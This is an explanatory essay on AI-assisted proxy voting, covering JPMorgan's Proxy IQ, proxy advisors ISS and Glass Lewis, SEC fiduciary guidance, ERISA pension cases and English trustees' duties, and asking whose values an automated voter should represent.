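# Whose Values Should an AI Represent When It Votes Shares for Millions of People?

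## How other people's shares get voted, and where AI comes in

Proxy voting means voting at a company's shareholder meeting by sending instructions instead of attending, often on behalf of someone else. Asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, cast most of these votes. The shares belong to funds and pension schemes, which bought them with the savings of millions of people. These people, called beneficiaries, bear the gains and losses. A single instruction usually covers a fund's whole holding in a company, so one vote represents many beneficiaries who may want different things.

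For about forty years, asset managers have relied on proxy advisors, firms that sell research and voting recommendations. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm announced that an AI system would do this work for its American votes. Such a system has to recommend a vote for or against each item on the ballot, and someone has to decide whose wishes or interests the recommendation should serve. Even without AI, several people between the saver and the ballot make that decision, mostly without saying so.

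### From the saver to the ballot

Suppose a saver puts $50,000 into an index fund, which buys shares of every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500. The saver owns part of the fund, but the fund owns the shares and therefore has the right to vote them. Because the fund has hardly any staff of its own, its board delegates both the investing and the voting to the asset manager that runs it.

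Some weeks before its annual meeting, a company sends out a proxy statement with the agenda, the background to each item and the board's recommendations. Most investors hold their shares through a bank or broker, and Broadridge, which carries ballots and votes between companies and investors, passes the papers on. At the asset manager, they go to the stewardship team, which tries to influence the companies the manager holds through voting and private talks. The team compares each item with the firm's voting policy, which is its written rules on how to vote on each type of item. A proxy advisor supplies research and a recommendation, and often the software that fills in the ballot to match the manager's policy. The team makes any changes it wants and sends the votes back. According to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026), more than 96% of the shares voted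 that season were voted electronically. The saver with $50,000 in the fund takes no part in this process and normally isn't told about it.

Shareholders elect directors on every annual ballot, and on most they also vote on whether to ratify the choice of auditor. Large American companies also hold regular advisory votes on executive pay, known as "say-on-pay" votes. Shareholders vote on mergers and new share plans for staff as needed. A shareholder can also put forward a resolution, known as a shareholder proposal. These proposals are usually advisory, and the board usually opposes them.

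Very few of these votes are close. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, counted the results for the first half of 2026 in the Russell 3000, an index covering nearly all sizeable American companies. Directors averaged just over 95% support, and only 50 got less than half the votes. Of 2,179 say-on-pay votes, 19 failed. Shareholder proposals got much less support. They averaged 24%, and 30 of the 398 that came to a vote won a majority. Proposals about governance, such as a right for shareholders to call special meetings, averaged 33%, environmental ones 12% and social ones 11%. Dissident investors also fought 36 contests with companies, nearly all for board seats.

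Savers' values would differ most obviously on shareholder proposals, which are becoming less common. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore count about a fifth fewer filings in 2026 than in 2025. The number may fall further because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, is rescinding the rule that puts such proposals on company ballots. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points, the shareholder activist McRitchie (2026) urges Congress to oppose the rescission.

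Broadridge handled 4,148 meetings between mid-February and the end of June 2026. JPMorgan's new system covers more than 3,000 American annual meetings, most of them held in those same months. Each meeting has a slate of directors and other items to vote on, so a manager voting at that many meetings makes tens of thousands of separate decisions in a spring.

### Why savers neither vote nor watch the voter

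If a company makes up 0.2% of the index, the saver with $50,000 in the fund has $100 in that company. A vote that raised the company's value by 1% would be worth one dollar to the saver, and only if the saver's own share of the votes decided the result. To cast informed votes, the saver would have to read a long proxy statement for each of some five hundred companies. Monitoring the manager isn't worth the effort either. American mutual funds publish their complete voting records every year, but a saver who read through thousands of lines would still be protecting only a few dollars, and any improvement in the manager's conduct would also benefit all the other savers, who had read nothing. The usual name for this is "rational apathy".

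In 2025, retail investors voted 28.0% of the shares they owned directly, the lowest level in nine years, while institutions voted 76.6% of theirs, according to Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025). Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, gives about 30% and 77%. Retail investors voted 2 billion more shares in 2026 than the year before, according to Randall (2026) in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, but they also owned 6 billion more, which would leave the rate roughly where it was.

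In Broadridge's 2025 figures, institutional accounts held 71% of the shares and retail accounts held 29%. At the turnout rates above, institutions cast about seven of every eight votes.

None of these percentages describes savers in index funds, who by default don't get a ballot. Some funds now let investors state a preference, and Randall reports that more than 400,000 people have enrolled. Broadridge's 2026 figures suggest that small holders' shares are voted at high rates when someone else handles the voting. Votes came in on only 42% of the shares in positions of 1,000 to 4,999 shares, but on 76% of those in positions below 1,000. This is probably not because the smallest owners read proxy statements more closely. Four fifths of the votes on those smallest positions came through Broadridge's platform for institutions, and 92% of the shares in managed accounts, where a professional runs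 the portfolio, were voted.

Companies have seen the same opportunity. Hunter describes programmes in which individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. The SEC's staff first cleared them for Exxon Mobil in September 2025, and for Goldman Sachs and Tesla a year later. McRitchie, who would rather let people base standing instructions on their own priorities, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided". Few used the programmes in 2026. They are a very simple form of automated voting in which the view represented is the board's.

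### The proxy advisors and their influence

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, and Glass Lewis, founded in 2003, dominate the proxy advice business. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) attributes their rise to cost, because regulators came to expect informed voting from institutions and most of them could not afford to research thousands of companies alone. ISS now has over 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300. In 2021, ISS had 48% of the market by assets under advice and Glass Lewis 42%, according to Banking Dive, which cites figures from Harvard Law School's governance forum. A later figure from the same forum puts their combined share at around 97% in 2024.

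It is harder to tell how far clients follow the two advisors, because an investor who votes as ISS recommends may simply agree with ISS. Lux and colleagues collect the main studies. Paul Rose of Ohio State University found 114 institutions, with $5 trillion between them, that matched one of the advisors on at least 99.5% of ballot items in 2020. About 95% of items are uncontroversial, so much of this agreement would be expected anyway. But even if every disagreement fell on the contentious 5%, these investors departed from their advisor on at most about a tenth of the contentious items.

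James Copland, David Larcker and Brian Tayan studied how 713 institutional investors voted on say-on-pay resolutions. When ISS recommended a vote for a resolution, 95.3% of institutional shares supported it; when ISS recommended a vote against, 67.6% did. Some of that gap must come from the pay plans, since ISS presumably objects to the worse ones. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick compared institutions with retail investors, most of whom never see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed management, institutional support was 50.7 percentage points lower, while retail support was only 1.8 points lower.

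Lux and colleagues treat the retail voters as a control group and conclude that the recommendation itself changes how institutions vote. That conclusion seems too quick, because people who skim a ballot and side with the board out of habit would not react to a bad pay plan whether or not ISS had spotted it. The gap between 50.7 and 1.8 is better read as an upper bound on the advisors' effect than as a measurement of it. The effect can still be large, since nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals in the seasons before 2019 were decided by a margin of ten percent or less.

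The largest managers are more independent of ISS. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast around a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. In 2016 and 2017, ISS backed more than 70% of shareholder proposals, while four of the largest managers backed between 14% and 33%. These figures come from a co-founder of BlackRock, which had an interest in showing its independence. An academic study found that when ISS and management disagreed, index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time. Shareholders can also disregard ISS's advice when they have reasons to be patient with a company. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that ISS opposed 36.2% of director nominees at recently listed companies in 2026, but nominees at those companies still averaged nearly 93% support.

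An advisor's recommendation contains value judgments, as a 2024 dispute shows. AtriCure, a medical device company, asked its shareholders to shield its officers from certain lawsuits, as Delaware law had recently begun to allow. Glass Lewis advised against the proposal, arguing that officers should be held to the highest standard of conduct, while ISS advised in favour. The firms had the same facts but disagreed about how to weigh accountability against the cost of nuisance litigation. Each sent its recommendation to every client on its standard policy, including those who would have weighed these concerns differently. ISS also sells consulting to the companies whose ballots it advises on, and Lux and colleagues cite research suggesting that this made it more lenient towards likely clients until Glass Lewis began covering the same companies.

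Both advisors have since been moving away from a single house view, Glass Lewis further than ISS. The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025) quotes Glass Lewis's admission that "a single perspective is no longer sufficient", which came after Republican criticism of its positions on diversity and the environment. The firm first planned to drop its standard recommendations at the start of 2027, but has delayed this by eight months, so the standard policy will apply to reports through August 2027, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026). From September, clients will choose among four perspectives. One relaxes governance standards for companies with strong returns, one applies core governance standards, and two add sustainability risks, over shorter or longer horizons.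 Meridian, which advises companies on pay, expects little change in votes on pay and directors because many clients already vote by custom policies.

ISS kept its standard policy for 2026, and Mayer Brown's *ISS Announces 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2025) describes the version that applies to meetings from February 2026 onward. ISS also ran about 480 custom policies in 2025. Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had promised no antitrust action against ISS. In September, ISS went to court to resist an SEC subpoena for its clients' voting data. As 2026 ends, both firms still issue standard recommendations, though one has set a date to stop.

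### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

JPMorgan was never a typical follower of the advisors. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had criticised them for years, and they had advised shareholders to vote against his pay and against one person being both chairman and chief executive. The bank's asset-management arm had already planned to remove outside voting recommendations from its internal systems by the end of 2024 and leave the decisions to its own stewardship team and portfolio managers, though it kept buying data and research.

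In early January 2026, JPMorgan told clients in a memo that it would stop using outside advisors for votes at American companies. Banking Dive, whose sister publication saw part of the memo, reports that a system named Proxy IQ would gather and analyse proprietary data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, and that JPMorgan believed it was the first major investment firm to drop outside advisors entirely from its US voting. The Wall Street Journal described the break as immediate, but a company spokesperson told Banking Dive that the changeover would finish within the first quarter. Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* points out that the firm may still be using advisors for votes abroad.

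The Journal's account, which Romanek quotes, is the most specific about the division of labour. JPMorgan uses the platform to manage the votes, and the AI analyses the meeting data and gives recommendations to the portfolio managers. On that description, people still make the final decision. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), dated April, three months after the memo, still set out a Proxy Committee, a voting process and rules on conflicts of interest. How much the portfolio managers decide in practice depends on how often they read a recommendation and reject it. A manager facing several hundred recommendations in May could approve nearly all of them unread, in which case the AI would effectively be deciding those votes.

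That rate is not public, and neither is much else about the system. The press accounts of the memo do not identify the underlying model, give an error rate, compare the system's votes with the stewardship team's earlier ones, or explain how the firm turns its written guidelines into instructions for the system. They also leave it unclear whether two portfolio managers who hold the same stock can vote it differently. There appears to be no published account of how Proxy IQ performed in the 2026 season. In the memo, JPMorgan promised to vote "solely in clients' best interests", but the published extracts do not explain how anyone works out what those interests are.

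Reports of the case give different sizes for JPMorgan. The $7 trillion in the Journal's story is "client assets", which include custody, brokerage and deposit accounts as well as the money the bank invests for people. The money it invests, called assets under management, is $4.5 trillion in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* and $4.8 trillion in Lux and colleagues, probably because the two figures date from different quarters. Lux and colleagues also give a figure of more than $7 trillion, but it combines JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. The investment platform that houses Proxy IQ carried more than $3 trillion at the end of 2024. The $4.4 trillion in a stewardship report from J.P. Morgan Asset Management is the bank's own balance sheet, not savers' money in a fund. None of these figures is the value of the American shares on which Proxy IQ advises, which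 must be well below $4.8 trillion because managed assets also include bonds, cash and foreign shares.

Wells Fargo followed within weeks. Its wealth and investment arm, which manages $2.5 trillion, announced an internal voting system on January 28 and said it wanted to "take more direct responsibility" for its votes. Lux and colleagues name no third large manager that has done the same. BlackRock has split its stewardship team in two, but that is a staffing change. In January, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (2026) called the use of AI in proxy voting "nascent" and expected more investors to build their own models.

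Smaller firms may buy AI tools for proxy voting from vendors. Broadridge is developing an AI platform that extracts facts from proxy statements several weeks earlier than proxy advisors usually deliver them, and leaves the recommendation to the client. Its reported accuracy is 95% before human review. If that figure is measured per fact, one in twenty facts is wrong when it reaches the reviewer.

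Lux and colleagues argue that AI removes the constraint that created the proxy advisors, the cost of reading everything. That seems right about reading. But AtriCure's shareholders already had two well-informed firms reading the proposal, and the firms disagreed about what mattered. Reading it more cheaply with AI doesn't resolve that disagreement. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, makes the sharper complaint that JPMorgan may have replaced the old gatekeepers with itself. For savers, the house view now comes from a different company.

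### Whom the vote could represent

There are five serious candidates for what an automated voter should serve. Suppose the software has read everything relevant to a proposal that asks a company to publish its political spending.

The AI could serve the beneficiaries' financial interest by supporting the proposal only if disclosure would make their investments worth more. This is attractive because nearly all beneficiaries want a higher return, so nobody needs to ask them. But they want it at different times, and a policy that helps one company's shares can hurt the rest of the portfolio.

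The AI could serve savers' stated values. Some savers would want the disclosure even if it cost them a little money, and others would object to it even if it made them money. Someone would have to ask savers what they value, and most have never shown any wish to be asked.

A third possibility is savers' informed preferences, meaning what they would want after learning about the question and thinking it over. These may differ from what they say in a survey, since few savers have a settled opinion on political-spending reports. But someone would have to choose what savers should learn first, or predict what they would conclude.

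The vote could also express the manager's judgment. The argument for this is that savers hired a professional and should get professional decisions. Proxy IQ, as the press describes it, comes closest to this approach, since it uses the firm's data and leaves the final decision to the firm's portfolio managers. But managers have their own interests too. A bank, for example, may want business from the companies whose pay plans it votes on.

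Last, the voter could have no view. The fund might abstain, or split its votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that new SEC guidance allows managers of index funds to stop voting. Not voting still affects results. Suppose a fund holds 10% of a company's votes and the other holders split 48 to 42 in favour of a proposal. The proposal passes if the fund doesn't vote, but fails by 48 to 52 if the fund votes against it.

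## What the law says a voter of other people's shares must serve

An American asset manager must vote a client's shares in the client's best interest. When the client is a mutual fund, that means the interest of the fund, which is legally separate from its investors. This rule narrows the choice among the five candidates for what an automated voter should serve, but doesn't settle it. Private workplace pensions come under a stricter statute, which ties votes to members' retirement income, while English trust law leaves some room for members' moral views. Legislators and judges developed these rules for human voters, but the rules also cover votes that software prepares, because the duty belongs to whoever has the authority to cast the vote.

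### Care and loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who manages another person's money or affairs and must do so with care and loyalty. *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (SEC, 2019) explains how these duties apply to voting. To act with care, a manager must reasonably understand the client's goals and investigate enough to avoid basing the vote on materially wrong or incomplete information. To act with loyalty, the manager must not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and must disclose its conflicts of interest and get the client's informed consent to them.

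Suppose a manager also runs the staff pension plan of a company whose shareholders are voting on executive pay. If the manager studies the pay plan thoroughly, concludes that it is wasteful and votes for it anyway to keep the pension business, it has been disloyal, even though it was careful. A manager with no such conflict is loyal but still careless if it votes on a merger based on out-of-date terms.

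In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), who heads the SEC division that oversees asset managers, notes that many practitioners trace today's practice to a 1988 letter about a pension plan. The Labor Department, which supervises private workplace pensions, told the cosmetics company Avon that, in its view, managing a plan's shares includes voting them, so whoever votes must do it for "the exclusive benefit of plan participants". Daly, whose speech appears in full in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, treats that position as common sense and objects only to what the industry later built on it.

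In 2003 the SEC applied the same idea to managers who invest for mutual funds and other clients. Its rule 206(4)-6 makes it a fraudulent practice for a registered manager to vote clients' shares without written policies and procedures reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in their best interest. The policies must also address material conflicts of interest (Asaro, Altman and Daniel, 2026, *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*). Whether a manager complies depends on its process, not on whether its votes make clients money.

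When the SEC adopted the rule, it wrote that the duty of care includes voting, but that a manager who misses some votes hasn't necessarily broken the duty, since a vote can cost the client more than it is worth. According to Daly, managers came to treat voting every share as the safe course anyway, and their policies now almost universally promise it. This benefited proxy advisors. SEC staff letters from 2004, since withdrawn, had also suggested that a manager could address a conflict of interest by handing the decision to an advisor.

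The 2019 guidance gave managers less reassurance. An outside recommendation may reduce a conflict, but the manager must still disclose it and vote in the client's best interest. The SEC also told managers with many clients to consider whether a single voting policy is in each client's best interest. Its example is a growth fund, which looks for companies that will expand quickly and may have different interests on some ballot items from a fund that invests for dividends. Applying thirty policies to the same ballot would be expensive for a stewardship team, but a language model should be able to do it for little more than the cost of applying one. Managers will therefore find it harder to use cost to justify a uniform policy.

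A uniform voting policy can create a conflict of interest, as a 2009 SEC enforcement case shows. Intech Investment Management had adopted union-friendly voting guidelines from ISS for all its clients while it hoped to keep and win business from union pension funds. The SEC brought the case, which Intech settled, because the firm's procedures didn't cover conflicts between its own interests and its clients'. The guidelines were a coherent statement of some clients' values, but the other clients hadn't asked for them, and Intech stood to gain from the choice. A manager that wrote one set of instructions for an AI system to appeal to its most valuable clients would repeat Intech's mistake.

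### What the December 2026 guidance allows

The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (IA-7041, December 2026) went further in freeing managers from the habit of voting on everything. A manager doesn't have to accept authority to vote any client's shares. It can agree with the client not to vote at all, even on a merger. It can agree only to vote "abstain", which helps companies reach a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. Or it can accept authority only over certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections.

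Almazora describes two other arrangements that the SEC approved. In mirror voting, the manager votes a fund's shares in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders vote. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or pick from a menu of policies, and the fund votes its shares in proportion to those choices. A manager that already has full voting authority can narrow it to any of these arrangements.

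All of them depend on full and fair disclosure by the manager and informed consent from the client. The SEC generally judges consent on an objective basis, and accepts that a client can give it implicitly, depending on the circumstances. If a contract gives a manager broad discretion and doesn't mention voting, the manager has authority to vote, so a firm that wants less authority has to put that in writing. The parties can't contract out of the fiduciary duty, which the SEC said in 2019 "may not be waived", but what the duty requires depends on what the manager has agreed to do.

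For a mutual fund, the client whose "informed consent" IA-7041 refers to is the fund itself, acting through its board, rather than the fund's investors. A board could therefore agree with the manager to stop voting the shares held by a fund with a million investors without asking any of them. The investors could find out from the fund's published documents. This is ordinary fund law, and boards make many other decisions the same way.

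Much of this was already possible. In 2019 the SEC gave examples of arrangements in which the manager votes as the company's management recommends unless the client objects, or supports every proposal from a particular shareholder whose expertise suits the client's strategy. It also allowed managers to skip votes with no material effect on the value of the client's investment. The more important change in IA-7041 is the emphasis on passive strategies, meaning index funds and funds that buy shares by a formula or quantitative model. A manager taking on a client with such a strategy should now consider whether voting at all is "inconsistent with" the client's investment objectives, in the passage Almazora quotes. The SEC is now inviting managers of passive funds to justify the votes they cast, whereas managers used to worry about justifying a vote they had missed.

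One reason is the fund's mandate, which for an index fund is to match its index. Daly argued in January that an index fund's manager should consider whether that mandate includes taking positions on corporate policy. The other reason is cost. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said on December 3 that managers should weigh whether proxy research and voting fit a low-cost strategy, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

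However, there is a good argument that voting is more valuable to a passive investor than to an active one. An active manager who dislikes how a company is run can sell the shares, but an index fund has to keep them for as long as the company stays in the index. Fisch and Schwartz (2023), in *Corporate Democracy and the Intermediary Voting Dilemma*, observe that the largest index managers can therefore improve a company's performance only by taking part in its governance. A fund whose only objective is to match its index gains nothing relative to the index when a company improves, since the index rises too, but the people invested in the fund do gain. Whether passive funds should vote therefore depends partly on whether the manager is serving the fund's stated objective or the savers' wealth.

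If AI can read the papers and recommend a vote for a few cents, saving money is no longer much of a reason to stop voting. The argument from the mandate is unaffected, because clients may still not have hired the manager to form an opinion on the vote. Stopping could also leave some meetings without a quorum. The SEC cites a September 2026 paper by Edwin Hu, Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy, who estimate that about 3% of meetings would fall short if index funds did not take part.

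### The SEC official who recommended AI agents

Daly gave his speech to the New York City Bar Association on January 8, 2026, within days of JPMorgan's memo. He was speaking for himself, not the commission, so the speech binds no one. Most of it is about proxy advisors, whose influence the president had ordered the SEC to examine a few weeks earlier. Near the end, Daly asked the audience to imagine an AI agent that reads dozens or hundreds of proxy statements, assesses them against "your expressed values" and produces many principled recommendations at almost no cost. He called this "a near-term reality".

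The word "your" refers to the asset manager, since Daly was addressing managers and their lawyers. Asaro and colleagues, summarising the speech for clients of their law firm, describe recommendations that match a manager's stated principles "and client preferences". Daly did not mention client preferences in the passage on AI, though adding them makes the proposal easier to reconcile with fiduciary duty. In the same speech, Daly warned index managers about votes that reflect a manager's or a proxy advisor's personal opinion on a social or political matter. The two remarks are consistent only if the "expressed values" are a voting policy that the manager has written for its clients' benefit. An agent that applied the chief executive's own politics would fit Daly's wording but breach the duty of loyalty.

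Under Daly's conditions, managers must train AI agents, review their output, and consider transparency, auditability and consistency with their fiduciary duties. The tools should enhance human judgment without replacing it. He didn't specify how much review is enough. He was more demanding about proxy advisors. Many managers use an advisor's recommendations as their default instructions, and Daly remarked that everyone knows how much effort it takes to override a default. He asked whether clients benefit from a manager's expertise when its votes on non-routine matters are nearly identical to a proxy advisor's standard positions. The same question applies to a manager whose votes are nearly identical to its software's recommendations.

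Daly also mentioned a concern that managers who habitually follow the same proxy advisor might become a "group" under American securities law. The law treats investors who act together as a single group, which can bring extra disclosure, limits on trading and the loss of some profits. Asaro and colleagues doubt that this would happen, because a group requires concerted action and two managers may not even know of each other. Their objection seems right for proxy advisors, and it would also protect managers who independently bought the same AI model and ended up voting alike. But a regulator willing to treat ISS's clients as a group could treat those managers as one too.

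Daly returned to the subject in July 2026 and encouraged managers to reassess their voting practices and talk to the SEC's staff, according to Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026).

### Who answers for a vote that software prepared

The asset manager is responsible for votes cast by its AI system. Atkins said on December 3 that managers remain responsible for their votes when they use proxy advisory firms, EconoTimes reports, and it is hard to see why using software would change that. In IA-7041 the SEC cites *Mosser v. Darrow*, a 1951 case in which the Supreme Court held a bankruptcy trustee liable for trades he had knowingly let his employees make in the securities of the companies he was looking after. A manager using an AI system is in a weaker position than that trustee because no employee could share the blame.

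The manager is responsible for the vote, but it isn't liable for every mistake, because its duty is to take reasonable care. Suppose a model misreads the terms of a merger and recommends the wrong vote. If the manager had tested the system, checked a sample of its recommendations and sent mergers to a person for closer reading, it probably met its duty. If nobody had looked at the recommendations since the system was installed, the manager would have great difficulty showing that it took reasonable care, even though savers lost no more than in the first case.

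The SEC's 2019 guidance on proxy advisors is the most detailed official account of reasonable care in delegated voting, and much of it would apply to AI systems. It suggested that managers check an advisor's capacity and competence, including its technology, and whether it has disclosed its methods well enough for the manager to understand the factors behind a recommendation. Managers could also sample the votes an advisor's software has filled in before they are submitted. They should consider a closer analysis when a matter is highly contested or the voting policy doesn't cover it, and they have to review their policies at least once a year. A manager can sample an AI system's votes as easily as a proxy advisor's, but the factors behind a recommendation are harder to understand when it comes from a language model, because the model's written explanation may not match what produced the answer.

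A supplement from the SEC (2020) addressed automated voting, in which a proxy advisor's system submits a client's votes without further action by the manager. A company might publish a rebuttal to the advisor's recommendation after the system has filled in the ballot but before the deadline. If the rebuttal could reasonably be expected to affect the vote, the manager would probably need to consider it. The SEC also advised managers to consider telling clients how much and when they use automated voting, because clients may not be able to give informed consent without that information. The SEC withdrew the supplement in 2022, but its reasoning still fits an AI system that reads the proxy statement in April and isn't run again before the meeting in May.

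A saver who thinks a manager voted carelessly can do little about it. The Supreme Court decided in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can't sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act, the statute behind rule 206(4)-6. In practice, a manager whose software prepared a vote answers for it to the SEC, which enforces the Act, and to the fund's board, which supervises the manager day to day.

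### Workplace pensions in the United States

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs private employers' pension plans. The people who run a plan, its fiduciaries, must act solely in the interest of its members, and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying the plan's reasonable expenses. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" means financial benefits, such as retirement income. A fiduciary therefore can't give up members' retirement income for the sake of a company's politics, even if the members care about those politics. ERISA also imposes a duty of prudence, which requires a fiduciary to act as a prudent person familiar with such matters would in the same position.

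ERISA doesn't cover everyone who votes shares bought with pension money. If a plan puts members' savings into a mutual fund, the fund's manager is bound by the SEC's rules and isn't an ERISA fiduciary for the fund's shares. ERISA does apply to the manager of a collective trust, which is a pooled fund for pension money run by a bank. Two workers with the same job, whose savings track the same index, could therefore have their shares voted under different laws because one employer's plan uses a mutual fund and the other's uses a collective trust.

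*Spence v. American Airlines* is the leading case on how these duties apply to a manager's votes. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline in 2023 and later represented a class of members of its retirement plans. His main objection concerned index funds without an ESG label that BlackRock managed for the plans. He argued that BlackRock used the funds' shares to press companies on environmental and social goals at the expense of returns, and that the airline and its benefits committee should not have allowed it.

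In January 2025, after a trial without a jury, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in northern Texas found that the defendants had met their duty of prudence but breached their duty of loyalty. He judged prudence by comparison with other fiduciaries, and the committee had monitored its managers much as the rest of the industry does. BlackRock was one of the airline's largest shareholders and had lent it money, and American had its own climate commitments. O'Connor found a breach of loyalty because he concluded that these corporate interests had influenced how the plans' fiduciaries dealt with BlackRock's voting.

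O'Connor ruled on the remedy in September 2025 and awarded no damages, because Spence had not proved that the plans lost money. But he issued an injunction that bars American from allowing votes or other stewardship for the plans to pursue non-financial ends. It also required American to appoint independent members to the committee.

One district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the failure to prove a loss weakens the claim that BlackRock's voting hurt anyone. But the split between prudence and loyalty still matters for automated voting. A plan that uses the same AI system as other plans, and checks it as often, would have a good defence on prudence. Under O'Connor's reasoning, that defence wouldn't protect it from a claim of disloyalty if it had chosen the system's instructions to suit the employer. A court examining loyalty would ask who wrote the instructions and why, which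 is easier to establish for a written prompt than for a committee's habits.

The Labor Department's rules have changed with the presidency. A 2020 rule, from the end of the first Trump administration, discouraged plans from spending money on votes that wouldn't affect their investments. The Biden administration replaced it in 2022 with a rule that dropped some of this discouragement but still required fiduciaries to vote solely in accordance with the economic interest of the plan and its members. Neither rule let a fiduciary give up members' retirement income for a cause. In May 2025, under the second Trump administration, the department told a federal appeals court that it would replace the 2022 rule.

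Both rules also covered pooled funds that hold money from several plans with conflicting voting policies. The manager should reconcile the policies as far as possible and otherwise, where the law allows, vote in proportion to each plan's stake. The manager can avoid such conflicts by requiring every plan that joins to accept the manager's own policy. So the department had accepted the principle of dividing one fund's votes among its investors, although the division followed the policies of the plans and not those of their members.

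### English trustees and members' moral views

English law started from a similar position. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), five of the ten trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped putting more money overseas, withdrew what it already had there and avoided energy industries that competed with coal. The five came from the National Union of Mineworkers and included its president, Arthur Scargill. Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them, holding that trustees must act in the best interests of the beneficiaries, which for a pension normally means their best financial interests, and must set aside their own political views, however sincere. Many beneficiaries were retired miners or widows, whose pensions did not depend on the prosperity of the coal industry.

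Megarry allowed for an exception. If all the beneficiaries were adults with strict views against alcohol, for example, they might not regard profits from brewing as a benefit. The members of a large pension scheme rarely all share such a view, so the exception as he stated it had little practical use.

The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, produced a more workable version in *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries* (2014). It separated financial factors from non-financial ones. Climate risk counts as financial if it could affect returns, and trustees should weigh it like any other risk. A non-financial concern is one that trustees want to act on for another reason, such as moral disapproval of tobacco. They may do so only if they have good reason to think that members would share the concern and the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to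 the fund.

Trustees can pass the first test without unanimous support. The commission thought they could sometimes assume that members share a view without surveying them, for instance about weapons that international conventions prohibit. If members are seriously divided, it is safer for trustees to consider only financial factors. The government's 2016 guidance for local councils' pension funds adopted both tests in almost the same words. Since 2019, most workplace schemes have also had to state whether and how far they take members' non-financial views into account.

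The tests allow trustees to act on a shared moral concern but don't require them to, and trustees can comply with the reporting requirement by stating that they ignore members' views. Many schemes also invest through pooled funds whose managers vote under their own policies, so a trustee who passes both tests may still have no vote to direct. The voluntary UK Stewardship Code has moved towards clients' returns. Its 2020 definition of stewardship referred to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society. The version that took effect in January 2026 drops that reference and defines the aim of stewardship as creating long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries.

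Even so, the Law Commission's approach suits an automated voter better than ERISA's in one respect, because it defines when members' values can count. Trustees need evidence of those values, and acting on them must stay within a financial limit. A system could check each proposal for financial risk and consult whatever the trustees know about members' opinions. If the trustees relied on a model's prediction of those opinions, they would need grounds for trusting it before they could call it a "good reason".

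### Whether managers have to ask savers what they want

Fisch and Schwartz argue that American managers are already breaking their duty because they don't find out what savers prefer. They start from the premise that a manager must vote in the interests of the fund and, ultimately, of the people invested in it. When votes concerned things like board elections and takeover defences, managers could reasonably treat voting as an extension of investing, since everyone in the fund wanted the shares to be worth more. But savers disagree about the values involved in votes on climate or diversity. A manager who has never asked savers what they prefer can't know whether a vote serves them, so the duty requires a reasonable effort to find out.

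Fisch and Schwartz propose "informed intermediation", in which managers would collect savers' views and use their own expertise to turn them into votes, much as an elected representative does. They oppose pass-through voting, in which savers cast the votes themselves, because they expect it to leave many shares unvoted or voted after little thought. They also expect it to return power to company executives, who paid little attention to shareholders when millions of individuals held the votes. Under their proposal, managers would have discretion over how to use savers' views, which may be incomplete, inconsistent or uninformed. Regulators would write the rules and require managers to report publicly on how they took those views into account. Savers could not sue, because the fear of lawsuits might discourage managers from experimenting.

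The main legal difficulty is that the manager's client is the fund. The SEC stated in 2019 that the contract between a manager and a fund defines their relationship, and that the fund's board sets the scope of the manager's voting authority. In *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), a case about hedge funds, a federal appeals court had similarly held that the client is the fund and not each investor, partly because a manager who owed duties to both could face impossible conflicts between them. In IA-7041, the "objectives" a manager must understand include the fund's disclosed investment guidelines and objectives. On this view, a saver has already stated a preference by choosing a fund with that objective.

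The SEC's long description of the duty of care in voting is a strong objection to the claim that present law obliges managers to ask investors what they want. It lists many things a manager should consider, and a survey of the fund's investors isn't among them. IA-7041 permits pass-through voting but doesn't require it. ERISA is a further obstacle for private pensions, to which Fisch and Schwartz extend their argument. Even a plan that knew exactly what its members wanted could not act on those wishes at the expense of their retirement income.

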